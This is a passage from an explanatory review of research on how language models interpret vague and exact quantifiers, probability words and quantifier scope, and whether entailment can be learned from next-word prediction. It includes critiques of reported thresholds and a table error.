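|A ∩ B| / |A| ≥ θ

Here A might be the set of balls and B the set of yellow things. Context can change θ a great deal. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) give the example that 20 people at a conference would hardly seem like many, but 20 toddlers might. For "few" and "less than half", the fraction has to be below the threshold instead.

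Text contains clues about how people use quantifiers. Jakub Szymanik, who studies them, describes an experiment in which people and models guessed a missing quantifier such as "few" or "all". The models did significantly better than people with one sentence of context and slightly better with several. So it was reasonable to expect a model trained on text to learn the ordinary use of "many".

Zhang and colleagues avoided "all" and "none" because a model can check them by comparing a number with the total or with zero. "Many" and "more than half" both require judging a proportion, so a difference in how a model handles them is less likely to come from the arithmetic.

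### The experiment with yellow balls

The questions had the form "There are 500 balls. 234 of them are yellow. Are many balls yellow?" Zhang and colleagues used ten nouns, including "balls", "cars" and "clocks", and 25 totals between 10 and 1,000. For each total they chose about 20 numbers of yellow objects, half above 50% of the total and half below. This produced 1,000 questions for each of the four quantifiers.

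Zhang and colleagues recruited 400 native speakers of English, 100 for each quantifier. Each person answered 50 questions, with no time limit and no calculator. They also answered two attention checks, such as whether all of 100 balloons were yellow when 99 were. The researchers excluded the 38 people who got one of these wrong, which left 362.

To find a threshold, they calculated the share of people who answered "yes" at each proportion. The threshold for "many" is the lowest proportion at which a majority said "yes", and the threshold for "few" is the highest such proportion. (Read literally, their written rule for "few" would select the largest proportion tested, but the values they report make sense only as the point where the majority changes.) There were about ten answers for each combination of total and number, so one or two people could change a threshold.

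A language model does not need to answer repeatedly, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Zhang and colleagues used

P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

in place of the share of people who said "yes". If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.30, the result is 0.6, which counts as a majority. They put every question in five different wordings and averaged the results. One of the five wordings listed for "many" asks about "less than half", presumably through a copying mistake. If the models really received that question, it would have inflated their errors on "many".

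The 15 models were six open base models, the instruction-tuned version of each, and three OpenAI chat models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and InternLM 2.5 families and had between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

| Quantifier | Average threshold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| many | 0.444 | 0.123 |
| few | 0.395 | 0.118 |
| more than half | 0.547 | 0.034 |
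| less than half | 0.446 | 0.067 |

On average, people began to call a proportion "many" at about 44% and stopped calling it "few" at about 40%. The thresholds for the vague words varied much more than those for the exact ones, as the theory of vagueness implies.

Most of the gap between 0.547 and one half comes from the choice of numbers, though Zhang and colleagues attribute it to people estimating the proportions. With 500 balls, the questions included 234 and 274 yellow ones and nothing in between, so someone who never made a mistake would still have a threshold of 274/500, or 0.548. Over the ten largest totals, a perfect answerer would average 0.537 for "more than half" and 0.430 for "less than half", close to the human figures. The gaps between the tested numbers also make the thresholds for "many" less precise. With 200 objects, the researchers tested nothing between 60 and 104, or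 30% and 52%, where people usually switch from "no" to "yes".

A model's error is the absolute difference between its threshold and the human one. If people's threshold for "many" is 45% and a model's is 35%, the error is 0.10. Zhang and colleagues report that the models had smaller errors on exact quantifiers than on vague ones, except for the small base models, whose errors were about as large as those of a model that gives the same answer to every question.

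They also found that small models were especially far from people on "few" and "less than half". Researchers had already disagreed about whether larger models handle "few" better. In 2022 James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen reported that they handle it worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Their test used phrases such as "Few postmen carry" and counted a model as correct if it found "oil" a more probable next word than "mail". Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, deleted the quantifiers and got almost the same curves. The test had measured how strongly models associate postmen with mail, an association that grows with size. Gupta instead kept the last word fixed and changed the quantifier, so that "mail" should be less probable after "Few postmen carry" than after "Most postmen carry". Larger models did better on this test, although the best of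 them, the largest GPT-3, reached only about 61%. But when Gupta compared each sentence with a version that had no quantifier, larger models did worse on "most".

### A discrepancy in the published results

Zhang and colleagues' table of average errors contradicts their main finding. The instruction-tuned models have an error of 0.161 on "many" and 0.309 on "more than half", and the base models have 0.210 and 0.313. On these figures, these two groups, which contain 12 of the 15 models, were closer to people on the vague quantifier, "many".

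Averaging cannot explain this. The bar chart of the same errors divides the models by size as well as by training, and Zhang and colleagues name the small base models as the only group that did no better on exact quantifiers. If small and large instruction-tuned models each did better on exact quantifiers, the two groups combined must have done better too. Zhang and colleagues also describe the GPT models as consistently closest to people and the base models as consistently furthest. In the published table, however, the GPT models have the largest error on "few", and the table marks the base models' smaller error as the worst.

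These contradictions disappear if the two middle numbers in the rows for instruction-tuned and base models are in the wrong order.

| Models | many | more than half | few | less than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, as published | 0.157 | 0.067 | 0.277 | 0.168 |
| Instruction-tuned, as published | 0.161 | 0.309 | 0.104 | 0.209 |
| Instruction-tuned, middle numbers exchanged | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.309 | 0.209 |
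| Base, as published | 0.210 | 0.313 | 0.163 | 0.341 |
| Base, middle numbers exchanged | 0.210 | 0.163 | 0.313 | 0.341 |

With the numbers exchanged, the GPT models are closest to people on all four quantifiers and the base models are furthest away. As Zhang and colleagues state, every group does worse on "few" than on "many", and worse on "less than half" than on "more than half". Every group also does better on exact quantifiers than on vague ones, except that the base models have a slightly larger error on "less than half" than on "few", which fits the exception they describe for small base models. The exchange is an inference from the paper's own statements, but a copying error is much more likely than a false main finding that happens to become true when the numbers are exchanged.

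### How much the result supports

Even with the numbers exchanged, the comparison favours exact quantifiers for a reason unrelated to the models. People's thresholds for "many" vary more than their thresholds for "more than half", so even a second group of people would match the first less closely on "many". Suppose the two groups' thresholds were independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation for each quantifier. A threshold from one group would then differ from a threshold from the other by an average of 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard deviations, which is 0.14 for "many" and 0.04 for "more than half".

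The GPT models' error on "many" was 0.157, nearly as small as the difference that might be expected between two groups of people. Their error on "more than half" was 0.067, almost twice the expected difference. Their errors on "few" and "less than half" were both about twice the expected difference. Measured this way, the models no longer do better on exact quantifiers than on vague ones. The calculation is rough because some of the variation comes from the gaps between the tested numbers, which are the same for people and models, but the study has no human-to-human comparison to use instead.

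The experiment also removed most of the context that is supposed to make "many" suitable for a distributional model. The objects were interchangeable, there was no speaker, and the colour yellow had no significance. Zhang and colleagues then averaged over the nouns, treating the nouns' associations as a source of error. So the experiment tested whether models share people's default threshold for "many" when there is almost no context, but not whether they adjust it to context as people do.

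The models differed from people in one systematic way. For 11 of the 15 models, the threshold for "many" fell significantly as the total rose. GPT-4's threshold fell by about 0.10 for each tenfold increase in the total, assuming the analysis used base-10 logarithms, as a second analysis in the paper suggests. People's threshold fell by about 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not read "many" strictly as a proportion and may use a fixed number instead.

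A fixed number is a legitimate reading of "many". If 100 cars count as many cars, the threshold is 50% in a car park of 200 and 10% in one of 1,000. In their own study of quantifiers, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the meaning of "many" in this way:

|A ∩ B| > n

where n is some large number that depends on the context. Zhang and colleagues mentioned the total in each question to encourage the proportional reading, and it seems to have worked better on people than on models. A model that answered by number would therefore differ from the people in this experiment without misunderstanding the word. Nor were the thresholds for exact quantifiers perfectly steady. The one for "more than half" changed significantly with the total in five of the 15 models, although its meaning fixes it at one half.

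No theorem implies that a distributional model must do better on vague quantifiers than on exact ones. Zhang and colleagues call this prediction conventional wisdom, and linguists formed it from experience with models that stored co-occurrence. There are reasons to expect a model of the full distribution of text to do better on exact quantifiers. Reports of elections and surveys often give the numbers that make "more than half" correct, and the same rule fits all of them. Writers who say "many" often give no numbers, and they don't all share a threshold. The maths and computer code in training text add more examples of exact comparison. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier discussions of distributional semantics may not have considered such material.

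### Newer models and words for probability

The models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models match people well on a related group of vague words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

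Together, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. People disagree about it too, with some giving a value near 0 and others near 50.

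The models rated most of the other expressions as somewhat more probable than people did. Their values for "likely" and "unlikely" were also more consistent with each other than people's were. The two values would add up to 100 if the words were exact opposites. They add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

To check whether the models use these words consistently, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stands for. A model that always ended up at 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average. Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited set of values, and with k evenly spaced values the average error is at least 25/k points. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its minimum error was about 1.7 points, and its actual error was 4.5. Four of the smaller models had errors above 25 points, including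 Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Zhang and colleagues also tested models from these two families, and their sample consisted largely of models from the same generation.

These results weaken the claim that language models are bad at vague meaning, but the test is easy because it gives the words without context, so a model can succeed by knowing the usual value of each word. Doctors and intelligence agencies publish scales that assign numbers to these same words, and those scales may have been in a model's training data. Petridis and colleagues also describe earlier work by Catarina Belém and others in which context distorted the values. Models gave the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement that was true according to the model, and this effect was much larger in models than in people.

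A plural without a quantifier can be vague too. "The balls are yellow" seems acceptable to many people when one ball in a large group is white, and when half are white it seems neither true nor false. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tests whether models share this tolerance. The models accepted the plain statement in 25% of cases when all but one member of a group had the property, 9% when the group was evenly divided, and 6% when only one member had it. They chose "neither" most often for evenly divided groups, at 56%, compared with 30% to 34% for the others. This is the human pattern, but it is weak, because people often accept the statement when there is one exception and the models usually did not. The models also showed almost no tolerance for exceptions to the negated statement, accepting it in 10% of cases when only one member had the property.

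### Quantifiers for pictures

In everyday life, people often say "many" after a glance, whereas questions that state exact numbers encourage arithmetic. Several studies therefore used pictures and models that process both images and text. Wong and colleagues collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who judged how accurately sentences such as "There are many horses in the image" described 1,089 photographs, each containing 2 to 100 objects. The number of objects affected the ratings most, while the area the objects covered and their real-life size had weaker effects. Together with differences among raters and kinds of object, these factors explained about half of the variation in ratings.

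Wong and colleagues then tested five models from before 2025, first by measuring the probability that each model gave to each sentence when asked to describe the amount. For two versions of LLaVA, these probabilities correlated with people's ratings, at 0.43 and 0.52 for "many" and 0.34 and 0.30 for "few". For the other three models, the correlations for all the quantifiers were between −0.21 and 0.20.

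When the researchers asked the models to rate the sentences from 0 to 100, as people had done, the ratings were unrelated to those probabilities. Most were at or near 0 or 100. The LLaVA models accepted "some" for any number of objects, as if it meant "at least one", which is its meaning in logic. Wong and colleagues conclude that these models use different processes to judge a quantifier and to produce one, and they suggest that judging depends more on post-training.

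The conventional view is that distributional models learn how people use vague words. This learning should appear most directly in the probability a model gives to "many" when it describes a scene. Zhang and colleagues instead asked models yes-or-no questions about yellow balls, which require judging a sentence. A model could use "many" much as people do and still judge such sentences badly.

Montero and colleagues tried to separate two possible causes of error. A model may misjudge how many objects a picture contains, or it may judge correctly and then choose the wrong word. Each picture contained 100 shapes, a mix of black squares and white circles. People and models chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, and also estimated what percentage of the shapes were squares. The researchers tested 240 people, 40 for each of six languages, and five models, which they ran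 40 times.

Two of the models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, had extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Montero and colleagues call them thinking models. They estimated the percentages much more accurately than the three general-purpose models. Their choice of words still differed from people's, so errors in estimating the percentages don't fully explain the difference.

"Most" requires more squares than circles, so it has an exact minimum. The thinking models kept to this minimum, while GPT-4o, one of the general-purpose models, used "most" for anything from a small minority upwards, with half of its uses between 40% and 70%. But the thinking models used the word most often for proportions between 51% and 70%, whereas people used it most often for 91% to 100%. For "many", the middle half of people's uses lay between 40% and 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for the thinking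 models. In four of the six languages, the thinking models did not differ significantly from people in how their use of "most" changed with the proportion, but they differed on "many" in five.

Montero and colleagues suspect that such errors come from the distributional basis of language models, which they think suits ordinary nouns and verbs well but logical words and numbers badly. This explains the general-purpose models' misuse of "most" better than it explains the thinking models' errors. The thinking models had learned the logical boundary of "most" but missed where people typically use it. A distributional account would predict the reverse, because text records typical use.

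Their other suggestion fits the evidence better. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can mark as correct. Questions about "more than half" have such answers, but questions about "many" do not, because speakers differ in how they use the word and a single speaker may vary too. This training would improve a model's grasp of exact quantifiers without rewarding it for copying human variation. If so, the pattern Zhang and colleagues found may reflect post-training more than the limits of learning from text.

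### Two quantifiers in one sentence

The exact quantifiers in these experiments appear one at a time, and people often combine them. "Every child climbed a tree" can mean that each child climbed some tree or other, or that there was one tree that they all climbed. Linguists call this an ambiguity of scope. In logical notation, the two readings are

for every child x, there is a tree y such that x climbed y

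there is a tree y such that, for every child x, x climbed y

The first line is the surface reading, because its quantifiers are in the same order as in the sentence. The second line is the inverse reading. English speakers find inverse readings harder, and Chinese speakers accept them less readily than English speakers do.

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested seven models in English and Chinese. They wrote a short story to fit each reading of a sentence, and took a model's preferred reading to be the one whose story made the sentence more probable. For "Every child climbed a tree", most models preferred the surface reading, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", people also prefer the surface reading, in which one child climbed them all, but the models that showed a clear preference favoured the inverse reading. Only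 the two versions of BERT matched people in treating inverse readings as less likely in Chinese than in English.

The method works less well for the first kind of sentence. If all the children climbed the same tree, "Every child climbed a tree" is true on both readings, so a model could assign it a high probability without using the inverse reading. "A child climbed every tree" is a better test, because a story in which different children climbed different trees makes it true only on the inverse reading. The probability of a sentence also depends on which words the story has just used, so it is a rough measure of interpretation. *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2026) reports that models' preferences changed when prompts gave them the identity of a monolingual or bilingual speaker. The models in the 2025 version are very old by current standards, and the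 largest has seven billion parameters.

Quantifiers can also nest inside one another. *Q-COMP* (Sun and Venant, 2026), a set of 14,160 French test items, uses descriptions such as "triangle connected to all the diamonds connected to at least one circle". Each scene contains six shapes with links between them. To find the right triangles, a model has to find the circles, then the diamonds linked to at least one of them, then the triangles linked to all of those diamonds. A program with hand-written rules of formal semantics supplies the correct answer.

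GPT-4o found all the matching shapes in 98% of cases when the description had one quantifier. The rate fell to 71% with two quantifiers and 30% with four. Sun and Venant conclude that the models interpret quantifiers correctly in simple phrases but do not combine them reliably. This counts against any strong claim that language models of that period had mastered exact quantifiers.

Many of the errors came from mishandling empty sets. For example, in a scene with no squares, every diamond fits the description "connected to no square connected to at least two diamonds", because there are no squares to connect to. GPT-4o wrongly answered that nothing fit in 36 of the 58 cases with two quantifiers where the set after "no" was empty. Qwen2.5-14B sometimes treated "all the triangles" as requiring at least two triangles. People also find it odd to speak of "all the triangles" when there is only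 one, so some of these errors may come from following ordinary usage instead of logic. Sun and Venant compare the models with the rules of formal semantics and give no scores for people, who might make some of the same mistakes.

On the version of the test that excludes trivial cases, further training on descriptions with one or two quantifiers raised Qwen's accuracy from 28% to 41% for descriptions with three quantifiers and from 23% to 40% for those with four. This suggests that the model learned something general about combining quantifiers, though Sun and Venant warn that it may have learned shortcuts that happen to work at every depth. We can also infer little from these scores about the best current systems, since the machine-checked proofs of November 2026 depend on far more complex combinations of quantifiers.

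### The dilemma

Zhang and colleagues found that language models did better where distributional models should do worse. They conclude that either language models are not distributional semantic models, or distributional models can do things that linguists thought they could not. They lean towards the second option because they found no feature that clearly disqualifies language models as distributional. That option would mean rejecting the third step of the four-step argument as a general claim.

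They do not say what replaces it. One possibility they raise is that a network's design leads it to develop internal mechanisms that resemble formal logic more than association between words. The switch-like components that Boleda collected would be examples. Zhang and colleagues consider the evidence for such mechanisms weaker than the evidence that models rely on the probability of text, as in the cipher experiments by McCoy and colleagues. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* takes their result as a reason to look for a different theory of meaning. That does not follow if the problem is the old expectations about distributional models, because one can drop those and still hold that a model learns meaning from use.

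The dilemma also depends on the same models being both clearly distributional and good at exact quantifiers. The GPT models came closest to people on "more than half", but their status as distributional models is the most open to dispute because they were post-trained on human preferences. The base models are distributional by any definition based on training signal, but even with the numbers in the table swapped, their average error on "less than half" was 0.341, which is very large for a threshold near one half. The best evidence for the dilemma therefore comes from the large base models, which did better on exact quantifiers than on vague ones, according to Zhang and colleagues. However, doing better than on "many" and "few" is still far from competence, and the models' error on those two words includes any error that comes from people disagreeing with one another.

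## Entailment and truth conditions learned from text

A model's answers about yellow balls show how well it judges a sentence, but not where the ability came from. Ordinary text has no labels for truth or entailment, so a base model can learn about them only if they affect which words and sentences people write.

### Antonyms and one-way relations

Doubts about whether distributional models can capture entailment began with word vectors. "Hot" and "cold" both occur with "water", "weather" and "soup", so their vectors lie close together, yet "The soup is hot" rules out "The soup is cold". *What do you know about an alligator* (Erk, 2016) describes a wider version of the problem. A distributional model may rate "alligator" as similar to "animal", "crocodile" and "swamp". Being an alligator entails being an animal, rules out being a crocodile and has no logical connection with swamps, but someone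 who knew only that the words were similar could not infer any of this. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, while entailment usually runs one way, as from "car" to "vehicle".

Part of the trouble comes from how researchers compare vectors. Henderson and Popa (2016), in *A Vector Space for Distributional Semantics for Entailment*, let each entry of a vector stand for the probability that some feature is known. One word then entails another if every feature known for the other word is also known for it. If the features are independent, the probability of this is

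P(x entails y) = product over all features of [1 − P(known for y) × P(unknown for x)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "crocodile" has the feature "alive" with probability 0.95 and "scaly" with probability 0.9, while the probabilities for "animal" are 0.95 and 0.1. To score whether one word entails another, we take the probability, for each feature, that the second word does not have it while the first lacks it, and multiply these together. From "crocodile" to "animal", the score is (1 − 0.95 × 0.05) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), or 0.94. From "animal" to "crocodile", it is (1 − 0.95 × 0.05) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 0.18. Henderson and Popa reinterpreted word2vec as an approximation to a model based on entailment. This substantially improved on earlier results at finding pairs in which one word names a kind of the other, even without labelled examples. Vectors learned from text alone thus held more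 information about entailment than their cosines suggested.

### Whether words or speakers entail things

Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, accept that word vectors do not supply truth conditions, entailment or reference, but deny that this is a fault. They distinguish what an expression means in general from what a speaker means by it on one occasion. Someone might say "The red cat is chasing a mouse" about a cat with orange fur, a cat that somebody has painted red, or even a red car driving behind a motorbike. Because the sentence does not determine which of these is meant, they hold that truth conditions belong to the speaker's message on that occasion.

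This seems to contradict our intuitions, since most of us feel we know what would make a sentence true. Westera and Boleda reply that we imagine a typical speaker when we make such judgments. "Jack and Jill got married" suggests that they married each other, but a speaker can add "to their respective childhood friends" without contradiction, so the suggestion cannot be part of what the sentence means in every context. Following Wittgenstein on the word "game", they argue that no definition covers all the uses of a word, which have only the word itself in common. The best candidate for its general meaning is then an abstraction over its uses, which is what a distributional model computes.

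They also argue that the vector for "cat" represents the word, not the animal. It summarises facts about the word, such as how speakers have used it and that it is a common noun. Although being a cat entails being an animal, being the word "cat" rules out being the word "animal". On this view, adjusting word vectors until "cat" entails "animal" makes them more useful for a task but worse as a model of word meaning.

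In their reply, Westera and Boleda defend the strong form of the distributional hypothesis for word vectors, but this leaves open whether language models can learn entailment from text. They discuss vectors that stay the same in every context, used alone or combined with simple arithmetic, and they expect a larger network to work out what a speaker means. A language model is such a network. If entailment holds between speakers' messages, the network still has to learn it, and a base model has only text to learn it from.

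Their argument also fits "red" and "game" better than it fits logical words. "All of the crops failed" entails "Some of the crops failed" whoever says it. People use "all" loosely, for example when they complain that all the shops were shut, but listeners recognise this as exaggeration because they know the strict meaning. Exact quantifiers such as "more than half" seem to contribute the same meaning to every message, which makes it harder to attribute entailment entirely to speakers.

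### Similarity as evidence about the world

Many people know that a banyan tree is a plant but would not recognise one. Erk takes this as a sign that a speaker can learn some of a word's properties from text without knowing which things it applies to. A distributional model that counts only context words close to the target tends to give high similarity to words for things of the same kind, such as "alligator" and "crocodile", while one that counts words across a wide span also gives high similarity to "alligator" and "swamp". Erk argues that similarity in narrow contexts is evidence of shared properties, because neighbouring verbs and adjectives restrict what a noun can stand for. The object of "eat", for instance, is usually edible.

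The evidence is noisy, so Erk represents a person's knowledge as probabilities over possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Suppose someone knows that crocodiles are dangerous animals and trout are edible animals, but knows nothing about alligators. This person then learns from text that "alligator" is very similar to "crocodile" and somewhat similar to "trout". Assume the person starts with even odds that alligators have any given property, similarity to crocodiles triples the odds for a crocodile property, and similarity to trout multiplies the odds for a trout property by 1.5. These factors are invented, and treating them as independent is a simplification.

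| Sentence | Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alligators are animals | crocodile and trout | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| All alligators are dangerous | crocodile | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| All alligators are edible | trout | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

Erk argues that the person's confidence should follow this order. Worlds in which alligators are dangerous have become more probable and worlds in which they are harmless less probable, so contexts have changed the person's beliefs about which sentences are true. This requires only the weak form of the distributional hypothesis.

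Erk's account covers nouns with a single sense, and it depends on the person already knowing about crocodiles. It also helps little with antonyms. Hot soup and cold soup share almost every property except temperature, so inferring shared properties from similar contexts would fail on temperature. A learner could tell them apart from longer stretches of text, where "The soup is cold" often comes before a complaint or a request to heat it up. Relations among whole sentences may therefore hold information that the neighbours of single words do not.

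### What a learner can work out from assertions

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody could learn to run programs in a programming language from its code alone. One objection is that programmers write tests. For example, a program may set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to hold, and people also tend to write true statements in ordinary prose. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a learner could infer from such assertions.

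They give the learner a far better position than any real model has. It can ask an oracle, an idealised source of correct answers, whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. It must then give each expression a representation. A separate program, without access to the oracle, must determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If this works for every expression and context, the learner emulates the meanings.

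Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it makes sense, as in arithmetic with fixed numbers. They call this property strong transparency. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one the oracle reports as equal to it. If single digits come first, "2+6" and "5+3" both lead to "8", so the learner represents both by the position of "8" in the list. Two expressions are equal exactly when their positions match. The learner receives only strings and answers about equality, never numbers. Merrill and colleagues also extended the result to other relations between meanings, so in such a language the right kind of answers would make entailment learnable too.

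Variables and pronouns break strong transparency, because "x" and "it" have different values in different places. To show the problem this can cause, Merrill and colleagues described a family of programming languages, each with its own number M, which is hidden from the learner and may be infinite. Every program contains a number n and a function that returns "true" when n is less than M. The learner can check whether the function's output equals "true" for any n it chooses, but only a finite number of times.

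Suppose M is infinite and the largest n the learner asks about is 1,000. Every answer is yes. The answers would be the same in a language where M is 1,001, so the learner would build the same representations for both languages. But when n is 1,001, the function returns "true" in the language with infinite M and "false" in the other, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. If the learner asks about larger values of n, the same problem arises with a larger finite M, so no program can emulate every language in the family.

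The proof is correct, but it shows little about learning from text in particular. A person who could run these programs but was not told M could not work it out either, since no finite number of runs distinguishes an infinite M from a very large one. This is the old problem of generalizing from finitely many observations to infinitely many cases, and it disappears once the numbers have a limit. Merrill and colleagues point out that a learner can then find M by repeated halving, which takes about 30 questions for numbers up to a billion. Their definition of emulation also allows no mistakes, although people make many. They claim no proof about natural languages, but they expect English to be harder than code because the value of a word like "that" can depend on the world as well as on the text.

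### How informative speakers leave traces of entailment

Real text does not come with an oracle, so any evidence of what entails what must come from ordinary sentences. In 2022 William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved that ordinary sentences would provide this evidence if speakers followed the principles of conversation proposed by the philosopher Paul Grice. Gricean speakers tell the truth and avoid saying what the listener already knows. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with someone who has just said "I have two cats". "I don't have a cat" would contradict this and "I have a cat" would add nothing, so both are unlikely to come next, but "One is orange" would be a natural continuation.

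The theory gives such a speaker a definite rule. In a state of the world w, after saying x, the speaker says y with probability

p(y | x, w) = exp(α × i(y | x, w) − c(y)) / Z(x, w)

Here i(y | x, w) is the information that y gives a listener who has heard x, and c(y) is a penalty for saying y, which is higher for longer sentences. α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative, and Z(x, w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the listener believes every sentence, the information can be measured as the logarithm of the factor by which y multiplies the listener's probability for the true state. A false sentence reduces that probability to zero, so its information is minus infinity and the speaker never says it.

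In this example, households with a cat and a dog, only a cat, only a dog, and neither are equally common. Their members can say "I have a cat", "I have no cat", "I have a dog", "I have no dog" or "I have a pet", or stop. α is 2, each sentence carries a penalty that halves its weight, and stopping carries no penalty.

After "I have a cat", two households are still possible for the listener. If the speaker also has a dog, "I have a dog" doubles the probability the listener assigns to the true household, so its weight is 2² × ½, or 2. "I have a pet" and a repeated "I have a cat" add no information, so each has a weight of ½. Stopping has a weight of 1. The weights add up to 4, and dividing each by 4 gives the probabilities.

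| What follows "I have a cat" | Cat and dog | Only a cat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a pet" | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| "I have a cat" again | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| "I have a dog" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| "I have no dog" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| "I have no cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stopping | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A plain average is right because the two cat-owning households are equally likely to begin with "I have a cat". Someone who reads only the text sees only the last column. After "I have a cat", "I have a pet" is half as common as stopping, but that alone does not prove it is redundant, since a sentence can also be rare because it is long. Repetition controls for this. A repeated sentence never conveys anything, so how often it occurs compared with stopping depends only on the effort of saying it. Here that ratio is ½ for every sentence, so "I have a pet" is exactly as redundant after "I have a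 cat" as it is after itself, which means that "I have a cat" entails "I have a pet".

The test compares the two ratios. Writing $ for the end of a text, the score of a pair of sentences is

score(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

With natural logarithms, "I have a pet" after "I have a cat" scores ln ½ − ln ½, which is 0. "I have a dog" scores ln 1 − ln ½, or 0.69. "I have no cat" has probability zero, so its score is minus infinity. According to the theory, entailed sentences score about 0, unrelated sentences score above 0, and contradictions score far below it.

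The general proof follows the same steps. The probability of x followed by y is the average over all states of p(x | w) × p(y | x, w). Substituting the speaker's rule, and writing g(x, w) for p(x | w) / Z(x, w), gives

p(xy) = e^(−c(y)) × average of [e^(α × i(y | x, w)) × g(x, w)]

Stopping conveys no information, so

p(x$) = e^(−c($)) × average of g(x, w)

Dividing these leaves a factor of e^(c($) − c(y)), and the ratio p(yy)/p(y$) equals that same factor because saying y again conveys nothing. Subtracting the logarithms cancels the costs:

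score(x, y) = log { average of [e^(α × i(y | x, w)) × g(x, w)] / average of g(x, w) }

If x entails y, then y is uninformative in every state where x is true, and the exponential is 1 there. In all other states x is false, so truthful speakers never say it and g(x, w) is zero. The two averages are therefore equal and the score is 0. The converse does not always hold, because the score can also be 0 when y nearly contradicts x, an exception noted in the original paper's erratum.

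Merrill and colleagues observe that if judging entailment captures meaning in full, the theorem shows that a model could in principle learn meaning from next-word prediction. The pet example gives a reason to doubt that judging entailment does capture meaning in full. If a reader took "cat" to mean dog and "dog" to mean cat, the table would be the same except that the household labels would be exchanged, and every entailment would still hold. Entailments fix how the truth conditions of sentences relate to one another, but not which actual households make "I have a cat" true.

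### The test on real language models

Real speakers may not follow Grice's principles, and real models misjudge probabilities, so Merrill and colleagues tried the test on twelve models, the smallest and largest from each of six families. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion. The sentence pairs came from four large datasets that crowd workers had helped to write or label: RTE (2,490 pairs), MNLI (392,702), WaNLI (102,885) and ANLI (100,459). The researchers had each model compute the four probabilities in the formula and combined them into a score, without asking the model any questions.

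The measure of success was the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen entailed pair would rank above a randomly chosen pair without entailment, so guessing gives 50 and a perfect test gives 100. On the four datasets, the largest Llama 2 base model was well above 50, though far below 100, and did better than a baseline that used only the sentences' length. But it did so with the sign reversed, because entailed sentences had higher scores than other sentences, although the theory implies that speakers avoid them.

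Models that predicted ordinary web text better also did better on the reversed test. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the results improved throughout training and rose sharply on three of the datasets after about a billion tokens. The researchers also fitted a small statistical model to labelled pairs, with only the four logarithms as inputs. The fitted weights generally had the same signs as in the reversed test, so the reversal does not come from a poor choice of formula.

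They then wrote simpler sentence pairs, each testing one kind of entailment.

| Type | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James | I saw James or Olivia | I saw James and Olivia | original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed | At least one of the crops failed | At least three of the crops failed | mostly original |
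| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed | Some of the crops failed | None of the crops failed | reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | reversed |

These results agree with the theory more than the headline finding suggests. The theory predicts that contradictions score below entailed sentences, and "None of the crops failed" contradicts "All of the crops failed", so the theory implies the reversed direction for quantifiers. "Liam baked Noah" is so bizarre that it would be improbable after almost any sentence. The tests of connectives and numbers compare an entailed sentence with one that is merely unrelated or stronger, and the original direction mostly worked there. Only the results for passives clearly go against the theory.

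The reversal in the large datasets is harder to explain, because it remained when the researchers removed the contradictions. Word overlap may be partly responsible. An entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it, and language models tend to give repeated words a high probability. But overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores still separated "Mia was seen" from "Olivia was seen", even though each repeats one name from "Olivia saw Mia".

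### Why the test might run backwards

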